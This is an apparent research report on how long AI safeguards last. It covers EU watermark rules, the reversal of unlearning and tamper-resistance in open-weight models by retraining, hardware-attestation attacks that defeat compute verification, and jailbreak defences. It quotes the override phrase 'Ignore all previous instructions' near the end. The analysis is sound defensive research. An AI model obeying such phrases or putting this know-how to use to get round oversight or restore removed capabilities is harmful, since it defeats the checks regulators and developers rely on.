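The duty took effect on 2 August 2026 for new systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the AI Act in July to give systems already on the market until 2 December 2026, the deadline listed on the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page. Organisations that publish deepfakes got no extension and have had to label them since August, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026).

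Fritz's study for the Commission, completed in October 2025, compared signed metadata, unsigned metadata, watermarks, and detectors that look for traces left by image generators. It found that none is a complete solution. The code of practice, published in June 2026, therefore asks for at least two kinds of machine-readable mark where one is not enough, and requires signed and time-stamped metadata. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so a watermark alone is sufficient under the code. This leaves text with the fewest layers of protection, although it is the easiest content to reword.

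Texts under 200 tokens need no watermark. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, put the limit at about 150 words and said that watermarks reduce quality only in very short texts. The earlier example also suggests a statistical reason for a limit, because a short passage gives a detector too little evidence.

The code is voluntary, but a company that signs can use it to demonstrate compliance. According to the European Commission, companies that don't sign must convince the authorities that their own methods are adequate. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The European Commission's list (2026) does not include the image-generation company Midjourney, Elon Musk's xAI or the Chinese developer DeepSeek, but the law still applies to them if they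 offer their systems in the EU.

Signatories must provide a detector, normally free of charge, and must make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027. This will help newspapers and regulators, but it may also help attackers. EFF warns that anyone with an open detector can keep editing a text until the detector no longer finds the mark. SDMI's contestants used the online checker in much the same way. At the start of December 2026, Anthropic was limiting its text detector to approved users such as regulators, journalists and researchers. The Commission's AI Office intends to review the code at least every two years, so a broken watermark could remain accepted practice for some time unless the office acts sooner.

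## Unlearning and tamper resistance in released models

A company that publishes a model's weights, the parameters set during training, loses the filters, bans and patches it can apply to a chatbot run on its own computers. Only safeguards inside the weights remain, and they must survive further training by people who want to remove them. This problem affects models close to the frontier. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) puts open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

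### How developers remove or withhold knowledge

Interest in unlearning, the removal of specified knowledge from a trained model, comes largely from privacy law, which gives Europeans the right to have their personal data deleted. The surest method is to train a new model without the unwanted data, but for a large model this can cost millions of dollars and take weeks, according to *Unlearning Imperative* (Kang, Bui and colleagues, 2025). Unlearning methods adjust the existing model instead. RMU, a widely used method, trains the model so that text on a forbidden subject produces activations close to random noise, while activations for other text stay much the same.

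Tamper-resistant training prepares a model for attackers who will train it further. In a 2024 method called TAR, the developer repeatedly simulates such an attack, measures how harmful the model becomes and adjusts the original weights to make the attack less effective. A later method, SEAM, tries to arrange the weights so that any training towards harmful answers also makes the model worse at everything else.

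Developers can intervene earliest by filtering the training data, leaving out documents on the dangerous subject so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) searched each document for terms linked to biological weapons and used a classifier on those with several matches to select which to remove. This took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model. A stricter version skipped the classifier and dropped every document with several matches, about 8% of the main training set.

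### Why removed knowledge returns

Unlearning usually trains a language model to stop using certain knowledge but leaves most of it stored, because the model does not keep each fact in a separate place where a developer could delete it. A little further training can reverse this, using much less data than it would take to teach the subject from the beginning. Compression can have a similar effect, because it stores each parameter less precisely and the rounding may erase the small changes that unlearning made.

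In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tested whether models still stored facts they had supposedly unlearned. They retrained the models on some of the removed facts, then asked about others that could not be inferred from the first set. The models recovered more than 88% of what they had lost, according to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026). The retraining could not have taught the models the second set of facts, so they must still have stored those facts.

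O'Brien and colleagues similarly found that circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's processing of dangerous subjects, quickly stopped working when they trained the protected models on harmless articles unrelated to biology. Models whose training data had been filtered to remove dangerous subjects learned nothing about those subjects from the same articles, because they had no hidden knowledge to recover.

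*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes research that found unlearning no more robust than training a model to refuse, because both mainly hide the model's knowledge. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers can reverse unlearning with fewer than 100 training examples.

### Restoration cost as a measure of strength

The closest counterpart to a security level for unlearning is the amount of further training an attacker needs to restore a capability to its level in a model without the safeguard. Researchers can measure this in training steps, tokens or dollars.

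In this measure, the equivalent of brute force is training a new model on unfiltered data. An attack that takes much less computation than that is a shortcut, and the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the two amounts gives the number of bits it saves. If restoring a capability takes a thousandth of the computation needed to train the model, the shortcut saves about ten bits.

Steps are the least reliable unit for comparing attacks, because the model learns from a batch of examples in each step and batches differ in size. TAR's designers tested it against attacks of up to 500 steps, with up to 128 examples per batch, for a total of at most 64,000 examples. O'Brien and colleagues tested their filtered models against attacks of up to 10,000 steps, with 16 examples per batch, for a total of 160,000. That is 20 times TAR's maximum number of steps but only two and a half times its maximum number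 of examples.

### The claims of 2024 and their re-evaluation

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), the paper that introduced TAR, reported "considerable robustness against a wide range of tampering attacks". But it also reported that when the dangerous knowledge stayed suppressed after an attack, the model did badly on other subjects too.

TAR did much worse in outside tests. O'Brien and colleagues report that Zora Che's team found it struggled to resist attacks of at most 16 steps. More broadly, *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a review which found that papers proposing a defence often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, whereas outside testers found that the best defences withstood several hundred.

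Hossain and colleagues attacked 21 open-weight models in nine ways, trying 40 settings for each attack. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge, because a badly damaged model is of little use to an attacker. They scored the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 1, and the attacks pushed every model above 0.74. TAR reduced the worst score by 0.12. However, the TAR model scored only 0.18 on general knowledge before any attack, compared with about 0.45 for the same model without TAR.

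Some defences did better against a deliberately weakened attack. Booster, for example, cut one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 when the attacker trained for at most 64 steps and only 2% of the training examples were harmful. Such a defence might help when a business weakens a model's safeguards by accident, but an attacker has no reason to stop at 64 steps.

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, got past TAR and SEAM without any retraining. On a model protected by SEAM, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 2% or less to between 73% and 96%, depending on the benchmark. TAR held up better. On one benchmark, the share rose from 5% to 26%, compared with 85% for the unprotected model under the same attack. These are worst-case figures, since a request counted as successful if any of 96 variants of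 the attack worked.

Both sets of tests measured whether models refuse harmful requests, and refusal is easier to undo than a lack of knowledge. Kuo and colleagues argue that the designers of these defences wrongly assumed an attacker would have to teach the model harmful behaviour, when the model had already learned what it needed in its original training.

### How much retraining filtered models withstand

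O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, one on all the data and the others on filtered data. They used a public set of questions about related biology as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on other subjects. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as models protected by methods applied after training.

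This is a large improvement on unlearning but still a small obstacle. The attack used about one token for every 1,800 in the original training, which is roughly 11 bits less work than training a new model. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that the attack would take about ten hours on a single graphics processor and cost around $50. They assume that 305 million tokens are enough to recover the lost performance, but O'Brien and colleagues describe that figure as the most their models withstood, so the true cost could be higher.

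O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run 100 steps could easily run thousands more. They expect the main expense to be the training data. The biology documents they used came from a project that had spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests. They suggest that collecting good material could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. Computation is therefore only part of the cost of restoration for anyone who does not already have the data.

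Filtering also does not stop a model from using information in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking prevented this, so they combined it with filtering, but no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage. They point out that a person who can find the right passage may not need the model much.

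| Defence | Result in its own paper | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| TAR | Considerable robustness, in tests of up to 500 steps | Struggled in tests of at most 16 steps; 26% of harmful requests succeeded on one benchmark with no retraining |
| SEAM | Designed to make harmful retraining ruin the model | 73% to 96% of harmful requests succeeded with no retraining |
| Tamper-resistance methods in general | Often thousands or tens of thousands of steps | Several hundred steps |
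| Filtered training data, 6.9 billion parameters | Up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens | Maiwald and colleagues price the same retraining at under $100, if the attacker has the data |

The figures for TAR and SEAM fell because other people tried different attacks. The number of tokens for filtering has not changed, and Maiwald and colleagues only converted it into money. People have also had less time to attack filtering.

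### Newer results

Several later experiments directly compared filtering with unlearning. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, removed biology knowledge from a small model trained on Wikipedia. Restoring it took 13 million tokens after RMU and between 85 and 92 million after filtering. They also reserved part of the network for biology during training and deleted that part at the end. Restoring the knowledge then took 92 million tokens, the same as after the stricter filter.

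Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases about medicine and kept the rest of each document. Recovering medical knowledge in their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, took 13 times as many tokens as in one treated with RMU. Their better-known figure of 7,000 instead measures how much less efficiently the filtered model learned about medicine during its original training.

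The largest relative gain came in November 2026. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical documents out of the training data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they used some of those documents in one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. In a model with about a billion parameters, restoring the medical knowledge took 2.09 million tokens, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone and 0.15 million after filtering and RMU. The advantage over filtering alone grew from threefold in their smallest model to twentyfold, or a little over four bits, in this one.

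Training a model this size on 2.09 million tokens still costs only about four cents, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token and at the prices Maiwald and colleagues use. That training restores only the ability to predict medical text. Even after much longer retraining, the model did worse on medical questions than the filtered one.

Token counts from different papers are not comparable. The attacker needed at least 85 million tokens to undo filtering alone in the Wikipedia experiment and 0.10 million in the medical one, although the second model was four times as large. This is probably because the attacker had to match different kinds of models. Shilov and colleagues used one trained on the same kind of biology articles, whereas Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered model had learned its medicine from general educational web pages, so retraining on medical papers soon caught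 up with it. A regulator who wanted to set a minimum number of tokens for restoring filtered knowledge would also have to specify the test for restoration.

Maiwald and colleagues measured the dollar cost of recovery for models that predict the properties of proteins. They left viral proteins out of the training data, then retrained the models on the missing data. Recovery cost between $47 and $79 for their largest model, which had three billion parameters, and roughly $15 for one with 650 million. Even at $79, retraining used less than half a percent of the computation that trained the larger model. Their tests measured general skill with viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm. But the missing data is mostly public in this field, so attackers would not face the expense that may protect language models.

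The cost rose with model size, and Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a serious obstacle for much larger models. All these experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones, so nobody knows whether the trend continues.

### Weights cannot be recalled

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that open-weight models "come with no undo button". Anthropic could take Claude Fable 5 offline to repair its safeguards, but a company that has published its weights can only release a better-protected version, and attackers will keep the old one, like an eavesdropper who has stored encrypted messages.

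Restoring a model's removed capabilities costs the most on the day of release, because computation later gets cheaper, attacks improve, and someone may publish the data an attacker needs. A developer who finds that restoration costs $80 cannot make it more expensive for copies already downloaded, so testing has to happen before release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) found only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported attacking it with retraining before release.

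Encryption might give developers some control back. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes early proposals to encrypt a model's parameters and keep the keys in the graphics processor, so that the model runs only with permission. Nobody has demonstrated this on a frontier model. As with DVD encryption, the owner of the processor would also have plenty of time to look for the key.

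### The value of a delay

A safeguard that eventually fails may still be worth having. If it keeps a dangerous capability out of most people's hands for six months, software companies can fix flaws and health agencies can prepare for outbreaks in the meantime. The TAR paper makes a related point, describing tamper resistance as a supplement to the broader effort to favour defenders over attackers.

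This argument depends on what causes the delay. Computation adds almost nothing, since O'Brien and colleagues finished their attacks in about 17 hours on two processors. Collecting the data and learning to use it could take an amateur months, but a well-equipped laboratory might need only days. The delay also ends for everyone as soon as one capable attacker publishes a restored model, or another developer releases an equally capable model without the safeguard.

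Keeping the weights private also provides a delay, because open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months. A tamper-resistant release should be judged by how many months it adds to that delay, but these experiments measured steps, tokens and dollars.

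## Attestation of computing hardware

The proposal to encrypt a model's weights and keep the keys inside the graphics processor assumes that the developer can remotely check what the processor is running. Attestation is meant to make this possible. It relies on digital signatures, which have resisted attack very well, and on the chips that produce them, which have a worse security record.

### How a chip proves what it is running

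The process starts in the factory, where the manufacturer sets a secret number in each processor's fuses. Intel keeps a copy of the secret, derives a signing key from it and issues a certificate for that key (Johnson, Makaram et al., 2025, *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms*).

When protected software starts, the processor hashes it to produce a "launch measurement". The processor then creates a report containing the measurement, its own firmware version and a fresh random number from the outside verifier, and signs it with a key that the manufacturer has certified. The verifier checks the signature and compares the measurement with the hash of the program it expects. The random number prevents the operator from passing off an old report as new.

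The software runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an encrypted part of the machine that even the machine's owner should not be able to read or alter. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protects parts of a program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a server with others. Nvidia extended the idea to AI chips with the H100, whose confidential version shipped in 2023, according to the blog Unmitigated Risk. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that a verifier then needs one report from the main processor and another from the graphics processor.

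On Nvidia's B300 systems, a customer cannot yet use attestation to verify the software that links the graphics processors, according to *The Serialized Bridge* (2026). *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes that attestation also doesn't show where a machine is.

### Uses in AI governance

Companies mainly want trusted execution environments (TEEs) so that they can use other people's computers without trusting the owners. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that a TEE lets different parties run the chip, secure it and control the data. An AI company could use one to run its model on rented machines without exposing the weights.

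Governments could use the same reports to check compliance. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) lists proposals to log training runs, limit the computing power available to unattested programs and verify the location of exported chips. The EU AI Act has extra rules for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and a regulator could use attested logs to check whether a training run had crossed that threshold. The logs would cover only the chips that produce reports, so the regulator would also need to know which chips a developer has.

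The interest in location comes from smuggling. Gomes describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, using false shipping papers. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in the US Congress. As introduced, the bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to start requiring a location check on advanced chips before export, and required exporters to report credible signs of diversion or tampering.

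A verifier can check a chip's location by timing its signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within a ten-millisecond round trip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. But a smuggler who had extracted the signing key could leave it on a cheap computer near the verifier and ship the chip elsewhere.

### SGX from 2015 to 2021

Intel released SGX in 2015. The original design trusted only the processor package and the protected program, and treated the operating system and memory chips as hostile, according to *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019).

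Foreshadow, published in August 2018, extracted Intel's attestation keys using software alone. Processors save time by carrying out some instructions before checking whether the program has permission, and Foreshadow used this to read protected data from the processor's fastest memory. Anyone with a stolen key could sign a report for a program that was running without protection. Intel, which had known since January, issued updates and replaced the keys. SGAxe extracted attestation keys again in 2020, as did ÆPIC Leak in 2022.

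Meanwhile, Intel weakened the defence against people with physical access. The original SGX kept a tree of counters that let the processor detect if somebody altered a value in memory or restored an old one. Each additional level of the tree covers eight times as much memory, but reading it slows the processor. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Poster*, report that the move to servers raised protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte, which would have required about four more levels.

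Intel removed the tree instead. In a paper Intel first published in 2021, Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that without it, the server version does not stop a hardware attacker from altering memory or replaying old contents, and keeps data secret only from an attacker who sees the encrypted data once.

### The memory attacks of autumn 2025

Three attacks in autumn 2025 exploited this change. Each used an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between the processor and a memory module.

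Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham presented Battering RAM at the end of September. The attack uses a circuit board that, according to KU Leuven, costs under 50 euros. The board makes two memory addresses lead to the same place, which gives the attacker access to protected memory on Intel and AMD servers. WireTap followed in October and only observed data, without altering it. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the equipment cost less than $1,000, and SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that the attack extracted a machine's attestation key within 45 minutes.

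Both attacks worked on servers with an older type of memory, DDR4. TEE.fail, published on 28 October, extended the listening attack to DDR5 and to TDX, again for under $1,000. Earlier researchers had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, which Chuang and colleagues call a vast overestimate. Paper designs for DES-cracking machines, by contrast, had underestimated the cost of the attack.

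TEE.fail relies on a weakness in how the server chips encrypt memory. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that the encryption depends on the memory address but on nothing that changes over time, so the same data at the same address always has the same encrypted form.

Intel's software signs reports with an elliptic-curve scheme. For each signature, it picks a secret number *k* and multiplies a point on the curve by *k*. To do this faster, it splits *k* into chunks and looks up each chunk in a table. Chuang and colleagues recorded the encrypted form of each table entry, then recovered the chunks of *k* by matching these records to the encrypted entries the software read.

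A signature contains two public numbers, *r* and *s*. If *h* is the hash of the report and *d* is the private key, then

*s* = (*h* + *r* × *d*) / *k*

where the arithmetic keeps only remainders after division by a fixed prime. An attacker who knows *k* can rearrange this to get the key:

*d* = (*s* × *k* − *h*) / *r*

The researchers needed only one signature before they could sign any report they liked, and Intel's system accepted these reports at its highest level of trust. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* gives the time needed as about 15 minutes.

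They also ran AI programs without protection while passing Nvidia's attestation check. They did this by presenting a genuine Nvidia report from a different computer, so they did not have to break Nvidia's chip. Nothing exposed the substitution because they had forged the Intel report. Schemes that build on the H100 also depend on the Intel report being genuine. *PAL*M* (2026), a proposal for attesting properties of AI models, assumes that both the Intel processor and the Nvidia hardware work as described.

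### Attacks on AMD and Intel in 2026

AMD's first SEV-SNP processors, code-named Milan, came out in 2021. Each attestation report includes the chip's firmware version, so verifiers can reject chips running old, flawed firmware. To stop old firmware from reporting a newer version, the chip hashes a 256-bit secret seed repeatedly, with fewer hashes for newer versions, and gives the result to the firmware. Newer firmware can therefore compute the keys of older versions, but older firmware can't compute newer keys because it would have to reverse a hash.

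An attacker who has the original seed can compute the keys for every version. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted it using software alone. They exploited a flaw in the chip's boot code to run their own program on its security processor. The program could not read the fuses that hold the seed, but it could write to them. A fuse can change from 0 to 1 but not back. They set one fuse at a time to 1, restarted the machine and checked whether its signing key had changed, which happened only if the bit had been 0. Recovering the seed this way takes 256 restarts, while guessing it could take up to 2^256 attempts.

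Two other attacks corrupted the measurement before the chip signed it, without compromising the signing key. One of them, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026), uses an interposer with $159 of parts to make the memory module silently discard a write, so the processor reads old data that still decrypts correctly. On TDX, the researchers used this to take control of the tables that map memory, then replaced their own virtual machine's measurement with that of a trusted one. Intel's firmware then produced a valid report containing the false measurement.

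Intel (2025) recommended a stronger memory-protection mode as an additional defence against attacks like Battering RAM, but DDRop's forgery also works in that mode.

XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's SEV-SNP that became public in November 2026. While an AMD server starts up, its security processor fills in a table of who owns each part of memory. The attackers redirected those writes to a graphics card, which left part of the table empty. They could then copy a harmless program's measurement onto a malicious one. A data-centre owner controls both the server's start-up firmware and the software that manages its virtual machines, which is the access an attacker needs according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026).

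| Attack | Published | Target | Means | Effect on attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow | August 2018 | Intel SGX | Software | Extracted attestation keys |
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | SGX, SEV-SNP | Board under €50 | Put SGX attestation keys within reach |
| WireTap | October 2025 | SGX | Equipment under $1,000 | Extracted a key within 45 minutes |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Equipment under $1,000 | Extracted Intel keys and got past Nvidia's check |
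| BadFuse (Shen and Qin) | May 2026 | AMD Milan | Software | Extracted the seed behind every signing key |
| DDRop | September 2026 | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | $159 in parts | Genuine TDX signature on a false measurement |
| Mior | November 2026 | SEV-SNP | Software and a graphics card | Genuine signature on a false measurement |

In a third kind of failure, an attacker lets a customer check a legitimate server's report and then diverts the customer's data to another machine. This requires neither a stolen key nor a false measurement. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (July 2026) described research that found this weakness in connections that combine attestation with TLS. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented the attack.

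The attackers in these cases read the key as the chip used it, changed what the chip signed, or passed along somebody else's report. None of them solved the mathematical problem behind the signatures. A security level of 128 bits measures only how hard it is to work out the key from public information. The signature scheme may also need replacing soon, because Intel's reports use P-256, the curve that Google is about to stop trusting for certificate authorities.

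Researchers first extracted SGX's attestation keys three years after its release. TDX, released in 2023, lasted about two years. SEV-SNP lasted less than a year; Shen and Qin report that another team extracted AMD's seeds in 2021 by disturbing the chip's voltage. Three well-known products are a small sample, but their lifetimes are much closer to those of copy-protection systems than to the two-decade lifetime of a well-known cryptographic scheme.

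### Why manufacturers exclude physical attackers

Intel said the interposer attacks fell outside the protection that its memory encryption offers and assigned them no CVE, the standard public identifier for a security flaw. After *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeated that such attacks were out of scope, and AMD took the same position.

Excluding hardware attackers is defensible for ordinary cloud computing. Customers mostly fear hackers and other tenants, and the cloud provider has guards, locked buildings and a reputation to lose. Protecting memory against hardware attackers would also slow down every customer's programs. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, argues that the exclusion made sense when listening to memory traffic took million-dollar equipment, but no longer does now that students can build an interposer on a small budget.

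The exclusion is a much bigger problem for arms-control-style verification, where the owner of the data centre is the party under inspection. The owner has the machines for years and can practise on spares. De Meulemeester and colleagues list governments that compel access among the possible attackers, and a government that wanted to hide a training run could order its own data centre to cooperate.

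The owner may need to extract only a few keys, because a verifier cannot tell whether a report was signed with a stolen key, even though each key belongs to one processor. Keysight calls this "Break Once, Run Everywhere." A list of approved processors would block keys from unknown machines, but not keys that an owner had extracted from its own approved processors.

Sakurai's remedy has the same difficulty. An organisation signs a certificate for the identity number of each chip it manages, and the verifier checks this certificate along with the usual report, which adds about five milliseconds. A customer can then tell whether a machine is in a well-guarded data centre or a stranger's basement. The scheme explicitly does not cover attackers who have physical access to the organisation's own machines, so it does not protect against an organisation that cheats.

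### How long a flawed chip stays in use

Firmware flaws take months to fix. AMD's security firmware for the Mior attack is dated 12 August 2026, but AMD planned to give server makers the remaining update only in December, and customers must then get it from them. The November patches from Intel and AMD covered more than 200 vulnerabilities, including critical ones in software for TDX, and *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that some fixes were still pending. Patches may also block only one route of attack. Mior was the third published attack in just over a year to corrupt the same AMD table during start-up.

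Nobody can patch a flaw in the silicon. AMD disclosed a flaw in Milan's boot code in 2021, but that code is permanent, and Shen and Qin still exploited the flaw in 2026. AMD replied that Shen and Qin's key extraction required no action because it depended on an already public flaw. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has said that it cannot fix its memory encryption with an update either.

The replacement time therefore depends on how long servers stay in use. Since 2023, Alphabet has spread the cost of its servers over six years, and since 2025, Meta has used five and a half. Amazon shortened the period for some of its equipment from six years to five in 2025, citing the pace of AI development. These periods are accounting estimates, and an owner can run a chip for longer.

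If a manufacturer needs an assumed three years to design and ship a corrected processor, and the last flawed one stays in use for another six, full replacement takes nine years. Processors with the weakness behind TEE.fail would then be fully replaced by late 2034, if work on a correction had begun when the attack was published.

If purchases stayed constant from year to year and chips lasted six years, half of the installed chips would still be flawed three years after a corrected chip went on sale. If purchases doubled every year, about 11% would be. A verifier could then refuse reports from old chips without excluding most of the world's computing power, but a government that wanted to cheat could keep its old chips and leave them off its declaration.

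In Mosca's inequality, *y* is about nine years here, while the three TEEs above resisted attack for three years or less, so protection fails even if *x* is zero.

### Seals, inspections and cross-checks

Supporters of verification reply that chips don't have to be secure on their own. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states don't divert nuclear material, combines seals, cameras and visits, and Gomes proposes an institution with a similar role for AI. Inspectors could seal the racks in a data centre so that nobody could fit an interposer without breaking a seal. They could also issue Sakurai's certificates in place of the owner, and revoke a chip's certificate if the seal on its rack broke.

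The seals would have to go on early, because an owner who had already extracted a key could use it from outside the sealed room. On Intel servers with several processors, the keys behind attestation are generated when the machine is set up, and Johnson and colleagues describe how to delete them and create new ones. Inspectors could require this after sealing. AMD's seed is fixed in the processor's fuses, so inspectors would have to reject any AMD processor whose history they did not know.

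Inspectors could also open machines at random. If an owner had tampered with 1% of them, checking 300 would give a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of finding at least one that had been tampered with, whether the site had ten thousand machines or a million. This assumes the evidence of tampering is still there when inspectors look. An attacker needs a listening device only long enough to extract a key, and KU Leuven's researchers say their attack leaves no trace.

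Seals do not stop Mior, because the owner can carry it out through software and an AI server already contains the graphics card it needs. Inspectors would also need to control the start-up firmware, or have evidence that does not come from the chip's report. Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to get such evidence in 2023. Chips would regularly save a fingerprint of the model in training, the developer would hand over a record of the training run, and inspectors would repeat parts of the run to see whether the fingerprints matched. A developer could not easily invent a record that passed. It could still claim that a chip had been idle, but power meters would make that claim hard to sustain for thousands of chips over several months.

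These measures require access to the building, which the owner has to grant. They could support an agreement between governments that accept inspectors. They cannot help locate a smuggled chip, because inspectors don't know where to go and the verifier has only the chip's signed reply.

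## Turning the cryptographic record into a forecast for an AI safeguard

Well-known cryptographic schemes have a median lifetime of about 22 years, but the trusted chips that rely on such schemes failed in three years or less. A forecaster needs to know why good schemes last before applying the cryptographic record to an AI safeguard. Five properties help explain why, and AI safeguards lack many of them. However, developers can patch some safeguards, which gives those safeguards an advantage.

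| Property | Jailbreak defences | Watermarks | Unlearning | Attestation | Effect on lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise definition of a break | No | For forgery, not removal | No | Yes | Either way, because people can dispute the date |
| Attack cost that grows exponentially while the defender's grows slowly | No | Only in some designs with proofs | No | For the signature, not the chip | Shorter without it |
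| Secret key | No | Yes, on the company's computers | No | Yes, inside the owner's chip | Shorter if there is no key or the attacker holds it |
| Open design | Rarely | Sometimes | Usually, in research | In part | Secrecy delays published breaks |
| Large body of experts | Many amateurs, fewer specialists | Few | Few | Few | Neglect makes a safeguard look stronger |
| Patching | Yes, within weeks | For new content only | Not after release | Firmware only | Longer for a service, not for any one version |

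### How the safeguards differ from ciphers

Cryptographers define a break before anyone attacks. Forging a signature, for example, means producing a valid one on a message that the key's owner never signed, which a computer can check. Jailbreaks have no such test because, as Rando, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Position* (2025), "harmful" output has no formal definition, so researchers usually ask another language model to judge it. Many of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is useless. Unlearning once had an exact goal, which was to produce a model indistinguishable from one never trained on a particular item. Developers now want to remove whole subjects, such as biological weapons, while keeping neighbouring ones, such as virology, and nobody has defined that goal exactly.

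If failure is defined vaguely, the same safeguard can have very different lifetimes. Claude Fable 5's safeguards lasted three days by the US government's standard but had not failed by Anthropic's. In a statement quoted by Willison, Anthropic called the jailbreak "narrow, non-universal".

A larger difference is the amount of work an attack takes. Adding one bit to a key doubles the work of searching for it and adds almost no work for the user. Carlini (2019), in *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, illustrated the difference with a half-serious comparison he credits to David Evans. Cryptographers want attacks to succeed with a probability of 2^−128 and call a scheme broken at 2^−127. In machine learning, a defence passes if attacks succeed half the time and counts as broken only if they always succeed. Carlini concluded that the field resembled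 cryptography before Shannon.

Secret designs are common in AI. Cakar's student write-up of Boaz Barak's AI safety seminar at Harvard lists earlier products that relied on secrecy and failed, including DVD encryption, a mobile-phone cipher and the master keys for airline luggage locks. Barak remarked that many people in AI had not learned from such failures. Rando and colleagues note that companies change their models without notice, so outsiders often can't tell which version they tested or repeat the result. A closed safeguard may therefore go longer without a published break, but a given period without one is weaker evidence of strength than it would be for an open safeguard.

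Expert attention doesn't guarantee progress either. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) says that researchers quickly disproved most papers proposing defences for image classifiers. According to *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, researchers know more about testing those classifiers than about any other problem in the field. Jailbreak defences have been studied less, although far more people can try to break one than can attack a chip.

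Patching helps less than it seems to, because a patch can block an exploit without fixing the underlying vulnerability. Carlini distinguishes the two, defining an exploit as a particular method of taking advantage of a vulnerability. He and others found that ChatGPT would reveal some of its training data if a user asked it to repeat one word endlessly. A monitor that stops repeated words blocks this exploit, but the model can still reveal the data in other ways. Some exploits also last a long time. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the phrase "Ignore all previous instructions" overrode developers' instructions to OpenAI's models for 22 months.

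### A watermark with a security level

One AI safeguard is much closer to a cipher. *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, which Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn published in February 2024, describes a watermark based on a standard hard problem called Learning Parity with Noise. The problem is to solve a large set of equations when some of the given answers are wrong.

The watermark replaces some of a model's random choices with the output of a code that looks random to anyone without the key. The key is a list of checks, each covering a few positions. After the detector removes a fixed mask, the bits in those positions should add up to an even number. Ordinary content passes about half the checks, while marked content passes noticeably more, even after some editing.

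*Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presented the first attacks 22 months later. The team included Xiaoyun Wang, who had led the attacks on MD5 and SHA-1. One attack detects the mark without the detection key in about 2^22 (four million) operations, which is trivial for a laptop. Another removes the mark, but the computation it needs grows exponentially with one of the code's dimensions.

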